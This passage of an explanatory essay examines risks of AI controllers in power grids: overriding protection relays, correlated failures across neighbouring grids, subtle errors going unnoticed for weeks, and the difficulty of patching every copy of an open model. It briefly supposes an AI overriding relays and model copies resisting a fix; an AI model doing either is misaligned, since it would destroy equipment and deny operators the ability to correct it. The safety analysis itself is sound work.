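Both grids came back partly because relays had disconnected plants before high voltage could wreck them. If an AI controller could override or delay those relays, the same voltage rise might destroy large transformers, which usually take more than a year to replace. Engineers can guard against this by keeping protection relays outside the AI system's control.

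Operators also had working grids next to the blacked-out ones. Western New York kept its power in 2003, and Spain drew power from France and Morocco in 2025. If one AI model ran all the neighbouring grids and failed in all of them, operators might have no working grid to restart from.

Anyone can tell that a grid has been restored by reading its frequency and voltage, but the effects of a long-undetected AI error may not be so easy to recognise. Suppose an AI system adjusts 200 plant settings a day and makes some subtle mistakes for 81 days before anyone notices. Engineers would then have 16,200 changes to review. At five minutes each, that would take one person 1,350 hours, or about 34 working weeks. Restoring an old copy of the settings would be quicker, but those settings might no longer be safe because the grid would have changed in the meantime.

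Finally, a repair has to reach every copy of the faulty software. OpenAI can stop models on its own computers, but no one can stop every copy of an openly published model that thousands of organisations run themselves. Even if the copies don't resist, each owner has to learn of the fault, believe the warning and install the correction. GE Energy knew which utilities needed its fix for the 2003 alarm bug, and it still had to send it to more than 100 of them.
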